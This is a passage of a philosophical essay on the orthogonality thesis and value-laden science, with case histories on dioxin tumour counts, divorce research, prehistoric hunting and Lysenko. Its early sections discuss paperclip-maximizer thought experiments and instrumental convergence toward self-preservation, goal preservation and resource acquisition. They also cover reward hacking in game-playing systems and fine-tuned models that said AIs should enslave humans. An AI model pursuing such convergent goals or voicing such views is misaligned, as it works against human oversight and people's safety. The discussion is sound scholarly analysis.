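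The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper about what advanced AI might do. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be highly intelligent in this sense and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to make paperclips. Bostrom allowed for some exceptions, since a very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He claimed only that such combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not that engineers could easily give a machine whatever goal they liked.

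Bostrom argued that the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate people by themselves. A strong enough desire could still outweigh those beliefs, or a brilliant reasoner might never form them. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. On Monday, this man would choose agony the next day over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought that was irrational, but Bostrom's argument required only that such a man could still be superb at planning.

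Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. He defends a narrower version, in which highly intelligent agents can have almost any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complicated to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that anyone who denies this has to believe there is some goal that no efficient agent could have. A human society that badly wanted to build an agent with that goal would then have to fail, even with a million years and vast resources.

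He also imagines an oracle, a machine that accurately predicts the results of any action it is asked about. Suppose it is connected to an agent of ordinary ability whose goal is to make paperclips. The agent asks which action would produce the most paperclips, does it, and asks again. Together they act as a superintelligent paperclip maker. To rule this out, one would have to say that nobody can build an oracle or that it would stop working for anyone with bad goals, and neither is very plausible.

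*A tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for switching between the claim that intelligence and bad goals *can* go together and the stronger claim that the two are uncorrelated. The first can be true without the second, just as some tall people are light even though height and weight are correlated. The weaker claim is enough to counter pure-fact rationalism, because if two equally able reasoners could know all the same facts and still disagree about which ones matter, then facts and reasoning alone don't settle which ones matter.

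### Two reasoners and one archive

Imagine that a flood threatens a town's archive. There are eight boxes of papers and dry space for four. Two advisers have read the catalogue. They are equally good at prediction and planning, and they agree about what every document would show. One wants to prevent as many deaths in the town as possible, and the other wants as many paperclips as possible.

| Box | To prevent deaths | To make paperclips |
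|---|---|---|
| Burial registers with causes of death | Keep | |
| Plans of wells and sewers | Keep | |
| Tests of ore from nearby hills | | Keep |
| Furnace logs from the ironworks | | Keep |
| Land surveys and maps | Keep | Keep |
| Records of prices and wages | Keep | Keep |
| Love letters | | |
| Sermons | | |

Neither adviser has made a mistake. The first adviser is right to let the furnace logs get wet. They won't change any decision about the town's health, so they are as useless to that adviser as the test was to the doctor.

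A cleverer adviser might well choose differently. She might realise that the ore tests would show where there is arsenic in the ground, and that arsenic gets into wells. She would then want that box too. But she would want it because arsenic kills people. Her intelligence found the connection, and her goal made the connection worth finding. (A historian of courtship would have saved the love letters at once.)

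With unlimited dry space, both advisers would save all eight boxes. That doesn't help the pure-fact rationalist much, because whoever kept the records had already chosen what to write down.

### How much the lists overlap

Still, the advisers agree on half of what they keep, and they would agree on much more in a bigger library. Both would want physics and chemistry textbooks and information about how the townspeople were likely to react to their plans. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Some things are useful for nearly any final goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. His examples include staying in existence, keeping one's goals intact, getting smarter, and acquiring technology and resources. Many kinds of knowledge are also useful for nearly any goal.

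Even if values select facts, people with different values often need the same ones. A librarian, for example, can buy a good atlas without asking about anyone's politics. Critics of value-free inquiry should take this seriously, because it is easy to assume that if values select facts, people with different values need different facts.

But convergence has limits, because which knowledge is useful depends on the goal and the circumstances. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with a reliable expert to consult may not need to know much either. The overlap also seems to be greatest for general-purpose tools and smallest for whatever is closest to the final goal. A socialist and a libertarian both want accurate figures for household incomes, but they disagree about the poverty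 line, which was the original dispute.

The overlap doesn't come from the facts alone, either. The maps are worth saving because both advisers want something, and an adviser who wanted nothing would have no reason to save any box.

### Whether full understanding would move the will

Immanuel Kant disagreed with Hume about reason. On the Kantian view, a fully rational being would see what morality requires and be moved to do it. If so, the paperclip maker has failed to understand something, and a better reasoner wouldn't have its goal.

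The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to prove something like this in *Reason and Morality* (1978), which Armstrong cites as an example of the opposing view. Roughly, the argument is:

1. Anyone who acts for a purpose must value the freedom and well-being that they need in order to act.
2. So they must claim a right to freedom and well-being.
3. Their only basis for the claim is that they are agents with purposes.
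4. Every other agent has the same basis, so consistency requires them to grant everyone the same right.

The second step looks weakest. A chess player can want very much to keep her queen without thinking that her opponent wrongs her by taking it. A paperclip maker could likewise guard its furnaces without thinking that anyone *ought* to leave them alone. It would then be claiming no right for itself, so it could refuse to grant one to others without being inconsistent.

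Other people rest their hopes on moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that a sufficiently intelligent agent must also be able to discover these truths, and that discovering them must compel it to act on them. He calls these three conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical that they all hold but doesn't rule it out.

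Internalism is the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, reports that in a 2020 survey about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards realism and 41 per cent towards internalism. If those opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism.

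Dung also argues that even if internalism were true, it wouldn't show that more intelligence brings the right values. Take a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice but doesn't care about following it. An internalist would say that the professor isn't making sincere moral judgements, because sincere ones would motivate him, but wouldn't predict that he will reform. Likewise, if a machine wrote a fine essay on the wrongness of killing and then killed people for paperclips, the internalist would conclude only that it hadn't judged that killing is wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

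That's a good answer to internalists who are making a point about what "judgement" means, but a weaker one to a Kantian who thinks that reasoning itself produces the motive. Bostrom replies to the Kantian that an agent could plan perfectly and still lack some other faculty needed to grasp moral truths fully. *The domain of orthogonality* objects that if moral truths are motivating, a large share of the combinations of goal and intelligence would be impossible. Whether this objection is right depends on whether an agent can get very good at predicting the world without grasping those truths. To predict people, an agent must know what they think is wrong, but it could know that without agreeing, as an atheist can know what Catholics believe.

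If the Kantians are right, that counts against the idea that well-informed people could disagree about values forever, but it supports pure-fact rationalism less than one might expect. The ideal reasoner would know which facts about the town mattered because she had understood, say, that suffering is bad. That is a value judgement, even if it is true and every ideal reasoner would make it.

### Two senses of intelligence

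In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) think that people who warn about paperclip makers use "intelligence" in two senses. *Instrumental* intelligence is skill at reaching a given goal. *General* intelligence, which humans have, includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence. But they say a machine that could take over the world would need general intelligence, and they see no reason why such a machine couldn't reconsider its goals too.

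Müller and Cannon's best argument is about which facts are relevant to a goal. A program that only plays the board game Go has no information about electricity. To become dangerous, it would have to work out that the power supply is relevant to winning, and perhaps that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent. They think it would be arbitrary to assume that a program capable of all that would stop just short of recognising that some goals are better than others.

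Häggström answers that the machine can consider whether keeping promises is better than breaking them, but it doesn't follow that it will conclude that it is. A more intelligent machine is less likely to reach some conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, because they are false. But for a machine that cares only about Go, "better" means "more wins", so it won't think a promise is worth keeping if it has no effect on its results. A moral realist will object that "better" doesn't mean "more wins". Häggström admits that there is "a bit of circularity" in assuming that an intelligent agent could have a fixed goal of this kind.

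Häggström has another argument that doesn't depend on the meaning of a word. An agent needs a standard to compare two goals, and until it has decided, that standard is its present goal. So the paperclip maker evaluates a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it would lead to more paperclips. Usually it wouldn't. Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy the paperclip maker but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip maker switches. It switches at once, because doing so leads to more paperclips.

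Müller and Cannon can correctly reply that humans revise their goals. But people do this by using some of their wants to criticise others. The adult who lets the child win at chess is still pursuing a goal, because she cares more about the child's happiness than about winning. Someone who revises her goals this way for decades, one at a time, may end up with very different ones. The fact that people reflect on their goals doesn't settle whether everyone who did this would end up with the same goals.

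Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, describes the possibilities in terms of endpoints, the goals an intelligent agent could settle on. Almost any goal could be an endpoint if the orthogonality thesis is right, while there is only one endpoint if the Tall Order is true. There could also be a few.

### Obliqueness

In *The obliqueness thesis*, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same. She rejects the idea that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence grows. She also rejects *strong* orthogonality, the view that it is no harder to build an intelligent agent with one goal than with another, apart from the difficulty of the goal itself.

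One of her arguments concerns consistency. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a penny for each swap and keep swapping until the money runs out. More intelligent agents tend to remove such inconsistencies, while less intelligent agents can't because it takes too much computation. So the kind of preferences an agent has depends partly on its intelligence.

Another is that a goal can depend on a concept that a person gives up as she learns more. Suppose a villager most wants to please the spirit of the river, but then studies hydrology and stops believing in the spirit. Does she now want clean water, regular floods, or nothing? Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating her old goal into her new picture of the world.

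Her third argument, which she considers weaker than the one about consistency, is mathematical. An agent's choices alone don't reveal which part of its thinking is belief and which part is value. Say Anna thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a flood. A flood barrier costs 1, and a flood without a barrier costs 10. Her expected cost is 1 with the barrier and 2 without it, so she buys one. Ben thinks the chance is one in three, but he counts any loss only half as much if there is a flood. His expected costs are:

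- With the barrier: (1/3 × 0.5) + (2/3 × 1) = 5/6
- Without it: 1/3 × 5 = 5/3

Ben buys a barrier too. His expected costs will always be five-sixths of Anna's, so they will make the same choice whatever the barrier costs. Someone who saw only what they bought could never tell them apart. This limits what choices reveal about people, but it doesn't make the chance of a flood a matter of taste. A long enough record of the river could show that Ben was wrong about that chance.

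Taylor guessed that intelligence and values are only about three degrees apart, which would mean they converge almost completely, though she said it was unclear what question she was answering. One reader suggested 60 degrees and argued that weak orthogonality holds despite her arguments, since an agent of any intelligence could in principle have any coherent goal stated in concepts that fit the world. That seems right. The villager can't go on serving a spirit she doesn't believe in, but she can learn hydrology and still care about the fish or about the mill. Pure-fact rationalism requires full convergence, which Taylor also rejects.

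### A tension in the critic's own case

Obliqueness is more awkward for critics of value-free inquiry than it first appears. They often argue that values shape how people see the world, including which concepts they use and what they notice. The orthogonality thesis seems to require the opposite, that an agent's intelligence is separate from its values. A critic who relies on both claims needs to explain how they are compatible.

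*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses the first idea to argue against the second. It argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. For this reason, it calls scenarios like the paperclip maker highly unrealistic. *Orthogonality is expensive* argues that a mind that could serve every goal equally well would take too many resources to build, so real systems give up some generality in order to specialise.

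The same problem arises with the advisers in the archive. They started out equally able, but after ten years with their chosen boxes, one would know a great deal about disease and the other about steel. It would be odd to still call them equally intelligent without saying at what.

The critic can answer this objection by claiming less. The argument against pure-fact rationalism requires only that facts and reasoning don't lead everyone to one set of values, so it doesn't depend on a clean separation between intelligence and values. If an organism's needs shape what it learns, then organisms with different needs will learn different things, which is what the critic said in the first place. The critic would have a problem if learning determined what an organism needs, but the evolutionary argument doesn't show that it does.

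But a critic who says that values shape inquiry has to allow that people can work out what is relevant to goals they don't share. If values shaped thought so completely that each adviser could understand only her own boxes, the two couldn't agree about what the documents show, and the example wouldn't work. Armstrong points out that a person with a gun to their head can pursue almost any goal the gunman names, and is no less intelligent than before. Similarly, the adviser who cares about saving lives could pick out the best boxes for making paperclips if somebody forced her to, even though she thinks the goal is ridiculous.

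### What trained models add

AI systems offer some direct evidence, because researchers can change one and test it again. Dung notes that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, engineers can choose nearly any reward and get a system that is good at earning it. Some game-playing systems learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing as intended. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave malicious or domineering answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. A version published in *Nature* in 2026 reported rates of up to 50 per cent in some models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for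 Emergent Misalignment*, found rates of up to 40 per cent in much smaller models trained on material such as bad medical advice, and about 99 per cent of the answers were still coherent. Coherence is only a rough measure of ability, but the models could clearly still give intelligible answers. The results also give Taylor some support, since training a model to write insecure code also changed its answers on unrelated subjects.

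These experiments show that a fairly capable system can keep much of its competence while the values it expresses change. One such system is enough to refute the claim that this can't happen. But the experiments don't show what an ideal reasoner would want. A Kantian can say that none of these models fully understood what it was recommending, and could say the same about any more intelligent model that behaved just as badly. No experiment could refute this reply unless we could recognise full understanding without first checking whether the reasoner behaved well.

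## Case histories: tumour counts, divorce and the evolution of hunting

Philosophers look to real research for evidence that values have affected inferences, since explaining how they could doesn't show that they have. Both sides of the debate have discussed a set of rat livers and a study of divorced families, while anthropologists have argued since the 1970s about who hunted in prehistory. All three cases are less clear-cut than their reputations suggest.

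### Three readings of the same livers

In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published the first long-term cancer study of dioxin. They had fed groups of rats one of three daily doses, or none, for two years, then killed the rats and put slices of their organs on slides. The livers of the female rats became central to the limits that regulators set for dioxin. Over the next 12 years pathologists read those slides twice more, without repeating the experiment. Douglas (2000) gives the number of females with liver tumours, benign or malignant, in each reading:

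| Daily dose (billionths of a gram per kg of body weight) | 1978, by Dow | 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency | 1990, for the paper industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 (10%) | 16 of 86 (19%) | 2 of 86 (2%) |
| 1 | 3 of 50 (6%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| 10 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| 100 | 34 of 50 (68%) | 33 of 47 (70%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

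The pathologist Robert Squire did the 1980 reading. The paper industry, whose mills produced dioxin when they bleached pulp with chlorine, asked for the 1990 one. Its seven pathologists couldn't agree on how to classify the growths, so they voted, and in their published account they called agreement among four of the seven a consensus. *Dioxin Detoxification Campaign Exposed* (1992), in which the environmental newsletter *Rachel's Hazardous Waste News* summarised a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, puts the number of pathologists at five. It adds that Squire also oversaw the 1990 reading and told the *Journal*, "This was an uncertain finding." The industry nevertheless told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that all the agency's analyses of dioxin were out of date.

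Who paid for each count doesn't fully explain the differences in the table. Dow had sold herbicides contaminated with dioxin, yet its scientists reported a strong link to cancer. If the newsletter is right, Squire helped produce both the highest counts and the lowest. Pathologists had also adopted new criteria for classifying rat liver growths in the mid-1980s. The client, the readers and the criteria therefore all changed between 1980 and 1990, and the table doesn't show how much each change contributed. The split votes suggest that some slides were hard to classify, since all the voters had the same client.

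The three readings also agree on more than the story usually suggests. EPA's *Carcinogenicity of TCDD in Animals* (2003), a draft chapter on the most toxic form of dioxin, points out that the lowest dose with a detectable effect on liver tumours was 10 billionths of a gram in all three. The size of the effect differed. At that dose, the share of rats with tumours exceeded the share in the undosed group by about 30 percentage points in the 1978 reading and 16 in the 1990 reading. Yet the ratio between the two shares rose from about four to nearly eight, because the 1990 reading also stopped counting most of the tumours in the undosed rats. The industry's reading therefore makes dioxin look less dangerous when judged by the difference between the two shares, but more dangerous when judged by their ratio.

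### From a slide to a river

Regulators mostly care about the extra cases, from which they calculate a chemical's "cancer potency". According to Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, the 1990 reading helped to weaken Maine's water-quality standards. Boyle (1994), in *Fish Consumption, Exposure to Dioxin, and Health Risk Assessments*, gives the formula behind a limit that the state proposed in 1992. (Boyle is an economist who had worked as a consultant for the paper mills.) In words, it is:

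limit = (acceptable risk ÷ cancer potency) × (body weight ÷ fish eaten per day) ÷ build-up of dioxin in fish

If a new tumour count halves the potency, the limit doubles. The state, with the mills' support, proposed a limit of 0.5 parts per quadrillion, while an environmental group wanted 0.01, which is 50 times stricter. The group used a higher potency. It also wanted to accept one extra cancer per million people instead of one per 100,000, and it assumed that people ate 32.4 grams of river fish a day instead of 6.5. The differences in accepted risk and fish consumption together make the limit about 50 times stricter. Unless the two sides also disagreed about something else in the formula, their dispute over potency explains very little of the gap. Most of it came from a disagreement about how much risk to tolerate and how much fish people should be able to eat safely. The Penobscot Nation,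 which had rights to fish for sustenance on a river with a mill, also wanted a stricter rule.

Douglas is interested in what the pathologists ought to have been thinking. Hiding the doses from them could make any tendency to call borderline growths tumours affect all the groups alike, and Douglas approves of this where it works. It couldn't fully work here, because dioxin had visibly damaged livers in the two higher-dose groups, which also had most of the borderline growths. The counts support this. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of livers with tumours fell by 16 percentage points in the undosed group and by 36 points at the middle dose. A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless can therefore foresee that this will make dioxin look safer, which is why Douglas applies the argument from inductive risk here. The case illustrates that argument well, but it is no evidence that values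 influenced how any of the pathologists classified the growths.

Another dispute was over whether a low enough dose of dioxin is perfectly safe. Douglas reports that countries which assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries like the United States, which didn't. The rats on the lowest dose had no more liver tumours than the undosed ones, but there were only 50 of them, so a dose that gave cancer to one rat in a hundred would be expected to produce half a case. The evidence for a safe dose was that nearly all the tumours in the 1990 reading were in damaged livers. If the damage caused the cancer, a dose too small to damage the liver wouldn't cause any. But according to the EPA chapter, male rats also suffered liver damage and didn't get liver tumours, so damage can't be the whole explanation.

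That is a disagreement about biology, and new experiments can help resolve it. The National Toxicology Program's *Target Organs and Levels of Evidence for TR-521* reports a later US government study of female rats, which found a benign liver tumour called an adenoma in none of 53 rats at the 10-billionths dose and in 13 of 53 at the 100-billionths dose. Douglas argued that regulators can't always wait for such results, since a single two-year study with 200 rats cost about $3 million in the 1990s.

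### A rawer description

Menon and Stegenga reply that the teams could plausibly have agreed on some more basic description of the slides. On this view, the tumour counts were conclusions that the teams drew from shared evidence.

The history gives this some support. Kociba's team had called many of the growths "hyperplastic nodules" (lumps of overgrown tissue), and the later comparisons list the same growths as benign tumours. Presumably everyone who looked at a given slide could have agreed on the width of the lump and the shape of its cells. Douglas objects that scientists make judgements even when they report "raw" data, but those judgements needn't be contentious. A laboratory could also publish photographs of the slides and let critics count for themselves.

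The reply supports objectivity more than it supports the value-free ideal. If the teams shared a description of the slides, they weren't living in different worlds, and each could check the others' work. But no regulator can set a limit from a description of cell shapes. Someone has to judge whether a lump is a tumour, and if values guide that judgement, they enter where the ideal says they shouldn't. Menon and Stegenga accept this, and would count such a judgement as a bifurcation point. Nobody has established why the readers differed, so it is unclear whether these slides contain a real one.

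### Divorce as a loss or as a transition

Unlike the pathologists, who agreed that they were looking for tumours, researchers on divorce have disagreed about what to look for. Anderson's *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* (2004) compares two approaches. The clinical psychologist Judith Wallerstein saw divorce as a trauma and a loss that marked children for life. Abigail Stewart and four colleagues, the feminist psychologists who wrote *Separating Together* (1997), also saw it as a loss, but one that involved a long adjustment and a chance for personal growth.

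These ideas led to different questions. Someone who thinks children need married parents will ask whether divorce harms them, and will compare divorced families with intact ones. Stewart's team thought this was like judging hospitals by comparing their patients' health with that of people outside. Couples who divorce were usually unhappy already, and even among couples who fight equally often, the ones who divorce are those who think things are bad enough to leave. So the team asked instead how divorced families differed from each other, and how each changed over time.

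The samples also differed. Wallerstein drew on clinical work, where people who are coping badly are more likely to appear than people who feel liberated. Stewart's team found families through court records of divorces. More mothers than fathers agreed to take part, so the team analysed mothers and fathers separately.

Stewart's team recorded illness, income and children's behaviour, but also what people thought of their own lives. Seventy per cent of the women said their personalities had improved since the divorce. Other researchers had found that divorce left women poorer. These women also reported lower incomes, but many were pleased with the change because they now controlled the money they had.

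The team also looked for effects that differed from one family to another. Children who were good at seeing other people's points of view tended to be better adjusted than other children if their parents fought a lot, and worse adjusted if they didn't. The team's explanation was that a perceptive child can make sense of a divorce that follows years of fighting, but is confused by one that comes without warning. Across all the families, these children were no better adjusted on average, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have concluded that the skill made no difference.

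### Anderson's test

Anderson's test for a legitimate use of values is that they must not "drive inquiry to a predetermined conclusion". A one-sided study can pass this test. Research on the genetics of cancer will miss the effects of diet, but this does no harm as long as nobody assumes that genes explain cancer completely. A study fails if its design gives its hypothesis no fair chance of turning out false. By this standard, the problem with Wallerstein's work was the sample. Thinking of divorce as a loss was legitimate, because a fair sample could have shown that the losses were small or absent.

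Stewart's team passes, in Anderson's view, because it reported things it didn't want to find. Some children seemed to do worse when their fathers visited regularly. The team disliked this result, so it analysed the data further and found that the harm came in families where the parents were still fighting, because regular visits led to regular arguments. The researchers then realised that they had checked unwelcome findings more carefully than welcome ones. They went back to a finding that feminists would welcome, that divorced mothers were better adjusted if they worked full-time, and found that it held only for mothers who had worked before the divorce, while those who had stayed at home did worse if they took a job.

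The test only makes sense if people can hold values without being dogmatic about them. Anderson argues that they can, because experience provides evidence about values. She imagines Diane, who longs for a political career, gets one, and finds the fundraising degrading and the victories hollow. Diane's misery clearly bears on whether the career is worthwhile. Anderson grants that no value judgement follows logically from facts alone, but replies that scientific theories don't follow logically from observations either.

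That reply works against people who think Hume's gap makes values immune to evidence, but it doesn't quite close the gap. Diane's misery counts against her career only if how a life feels to the person living it matters to how well it is going. Nearly everyone accepts that it does, but a stern believer in duty might say that she should carry on regardless, and her feelings alone couldn't prove him wrong.

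### What critics can say about the test

Menon and Stegenga's framework suggests that the case poses no threat to the value-free ideal, since the claim that some children of divorced parents suffer for years doesn't contradict the claim that most divorced women think they have grown. If so, values influenced which facts were selected but not what was inferred from them. This accounts for much of the case, but the decision about when to stop analysing is harder to fit into the framework. The team kept analysing the result about fathers' visits because it was unwelcome, and its advice changed from "visit less" to "visit less predictably".

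That episode also raises a statistical problem. If researchers check 20 possible interactions at the 5 per cent level and none of them is real, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look real. Anderson's remedy of treating welcome and unwelcome findings alike stops the errors from all favouring one side, but it doesn't make them rarer. To find out whether irregular visits really are better for these children, researchers would have to test the idea on new families.

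Anderson also claims that the team's feminist values made the research more fruitful. She argues that people who doubt that one way of life suits everyone will look for differences between individuals, while people who think one does will be content with averages. That may be what happened here, but a traditionalist well trained in statistics would look for the same differences, and a feminist might not. The team's approach also had a drawback. Without a comparison group, the 70 per cent figure can't show that divorce improved anyone, because plenty of women who stayed married might also say they had improved over the same years.

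Other critics think the test gives evidence too much authority. Matthew Brown has objected to the rule, common even among opponents of the value-free ideal, that evidence always takes precedence when it conflicts with values. He argues that observations can be shoddy and values well founded. He is right that observations can be shoddy, but in practice a researcher who rejects a result because it offends her values should be able to find something else wrong with it. If she can't, she should publish it, as Anderson's test requires.

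Studies can also pass this test to different degrees. A study that asks only about sadness, illness and bad behaviour could find that divorce does no harm, but it could not find that divorce is good for some people. Anderson would call that study legitimate but less fruitful than one that asks about both harms and benefits. A reader who sees only its results could easily think it had looked for benefits too.

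### Man the hunter, woman the gatherer

In 1966 anthropologists met in Chicago for a conference called "Man the Hunter". In the book that followed, Sherwood Washburn and C. S. Lancaster argued that human intellect, emotions and social life were products of success at hunting, which they took to be men's work. In the same book, however, Richard Lee reported that the !Kung of the Kalahari got most of their food from plants, which women mostly gathered.

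Sally Slocum, in an essay first published in 1971, asked what women were supposed to have been doing while men evolved. She suggested that some of the first inventions were slings for babies and containers for food. In the later 1970s, Nancy Tanner and Adrienne Zihlman developed a full alternative to the hunting account, in which mothers who gathered food and shared it with their children drove the early changes. In 1983 Helen Longino and Ruth Doell compared the two accounts and found that they assign different uses to the same objects. A chipped stone is a weapon or a butcher's knife in the hunting account and a tool for preparing plants in the other. Longino and Doell thought neither account had the evidence to rule out the other.

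This is a good example of underdetermination, and of how people with new values can notice a gap that others have missed. It is weaker evidence that sexism caused the original theory. Stone and bone survive for a million years while digging sticks and baskets rot, so even an archaeologist with no views about women would find more traces of hunting than of gathering. Sexism and the uneven survival of evidence probably both played a part.

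The argument flared up again in June 2023, when Abigail Anderson, Cara Wall-Scheffler and three colleagues published "The Myth of Man the Hunter" in *PLOS ONE*. They began with 391 foraging societies in a database of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' descriptions of how particular peoples live, and kept the 63 for which they found explicit descriptions of hunting. They coded 50 of these, or 79 per cent, as having a record of women hunting. In 41 societies there was information on whether the women set out to hunt or killed animals they came across while doing something else, and they coded the hunting as intentional in 36. Of the 45 societies with information about the size of the prey, they coded 21 as small game, 7 as medium, 15 as large and 2 as all sizes.

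In 2024 Vivek Venkataraman and a large group of specialists on foraging peoples published a rebuttal in *Evolution and Human Behavior*. They agreed that women sometimes hunt and that it is useful to correct anyone who thinks otherwise. But they found bias in the study's selection of societies and many errors in its coding of them, and said these all skewed the result in the same direction. They concluded that the study hadn't overturned the large body of evidence that men and women in foraging societies do different work, with men doing most of the hunting.

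The study left out 328 of the 391 societies. If women hunted in none of those, the figure for all 391 would be 13 per cent, and if they hunted in all of them it would be 97 per cent. The 79 per cent figure holds for the whole group only if the 63 are typical. There is reason to doubt that they are, because an ethnographer who sees a woman spear a pig will probably write it down, but one who never sees it may not think to record that it didn't happen.

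The coding rule matters just as much. Among the Agta of the Philippines, women regularly hunted wild pigs and deer with dogs. Under a yes-or-no rule, the Agta get the same code as a society where women make one hunting trip in a hundred. In principle, women could hunt in every society while men brought home 95 per cent of the meat. So "women hunt in most foraging societies" and "men do most of the hunting" can both be true, and much of the dispute is about which to emphasise. The word "myth" in the title suggested that the first refutes the second.

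The 2023 study's errors all point the same way, which could reflect wishful thinking driven by feminist values or a single bad rule, such as keeping only the societies with explicit descriptions. Feminist values also didn't dictate the study's answer. Critics in the 1970s wanted anthropologists to stop treating hunting as the activity that mattered, and the 2024 rebuttal contains a similar complaint, that a narrow focus on hunting belittles the other work women do. Better sampling and a finer scale could largely resolve the dispute over the actual numbers.

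### Lysenko

The standard cautionary tale for defenders of the value-free ideal is Soviet genetics. Menon and Stegenga cite it as one of the epic failures that came from letting values into scientific reasoning. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko became known in the late 1920s for chilling and moistening wheat seeds to change when the plants matured. He later claimed that plants could pass such changes on to their offspring, and he rejected Mendelian genetics, with its stable genes, as alien to Soviet principles. Much of his evidence came from questionnaires that collective farms filled in, at a time when reporting failure was dangerous.

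Soviet police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. At a meeting of the agricultural academy in August 1948, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. After that, Soviet biologists couldn't openly teach or study Mendelian genetics until the mid-1960s.

Lysenko's programme clearly fails Anderson's test, since no result could have counted against it. But it is less clear that socialist values were to blame. The American geneticist Hermann Muller, a committed socialist who had moved to the Soviet Union to work, publicly defended Mendelian genetics against Lysenko in 1936. The historian Kirill Rossianov has shown that Stalin himself edited Lysenko's 1948 speech. Stalin wrote "Ha-ha-ha" in the margin beside the draft's claim that all science has a class character, and asked about mathematics.

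So people could share the ideology and still reject Lysenko's biology. The error lasted for decades because the state imprisoned or dismissed those who pointed it out. A government could do the same in the name of value-free science, with no better results. Still, Lysenko's case is evidence against the view that values in science are harmless if sincerely held. It also shows why defenders of the value-free ideal want a rule simple enough to invoke against a powerful colleague.

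### What a case history can show

A good case history shows how an influence works. Without the rat liver case, a reader might not guess that how researchers classify doubtful cells could matter to a paper mill, or that hiding the doses wouldn't solve the problem. Case histories can also refute sweeping claims, such as the claim that researchers with political values only ever find what they want, since Stewart's team published results it disliked.

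Case histories can't show how common such influences are, because philosophers choose striking ones. Menon and Stegenga note that Soviet genetics and the study of apes and monkeys before the 1970s are standard examples in this literature. Nobody writes up the thousands of studies in which a scientist's politics made no difference, so estimating the frequency of bias from these cases would be like estimating the safety of flying from a book about plane crashes. Both sides can also use the same case. Menon and Stegenga cite the male primatologists who misunderstood female primates as a warning against values in science, while feminists cite the women who corrected them as an argument for more values in science.

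A case history also cannot show what researchers with other values would have found. Nobody knows what Wallerstein would have concluded from a sample of families in court records, or whether a team hoping to vindicate "Man the Hunter" would have coded the same 63 societies more carefully. The rat liver case comes closest, because three sets of readers examined the same slides, but they worked in different years, under different criteria and for different clients. To isolate the effect of values, someone would have to give the same slides and criteria to many pathologists who differed only in their values.

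## Experiments in which many researchers analyse the same data

In a many-analysts study, organisers give independent analysts the same dataset and the same question, then compare their answers. Any disagreement can't be due to analysts having sampled different people or worked years apart. The organisers can also ask the analysts about their politics beforehand and check whether their answers correlate with their political views.

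Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues published the first well-known experiment of this kind in 2018. They gave 29 teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players and nine didn't. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for those players to almost three times the odds. The analysts' prior beliefs didn't readily explain the differences in their results.

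The German sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reanalysed the data in 2021 and concluded that the results had varied because the research question was ambiguous. One team might ask whether dark-skinned players get more red cards overall, and another whether they get more than light-skinned players in the same position. When they specified a precise question, the results varied only within a narrow range. If they are right, the teams differed mostly in selecting a question to answer rather than in drawing inferences from the data.

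### How far results scatter

Organisers may pick questions they expect analysts to disagree about, so a few famous examples could exaggerate how much analysts disagree. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, avoided this by drawing a random sample of 100 published studies. They gave one claim from each study, with the original data, to at least five analysts. In all, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

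Aczel and colleagues measured effects in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. They counted a result as the same if it was within 0.05 of the original, which for men's heights would be about a third of a centimetre. Only 34 per cent of the reanalyses came that close, and 57 per cent came within 0.20.

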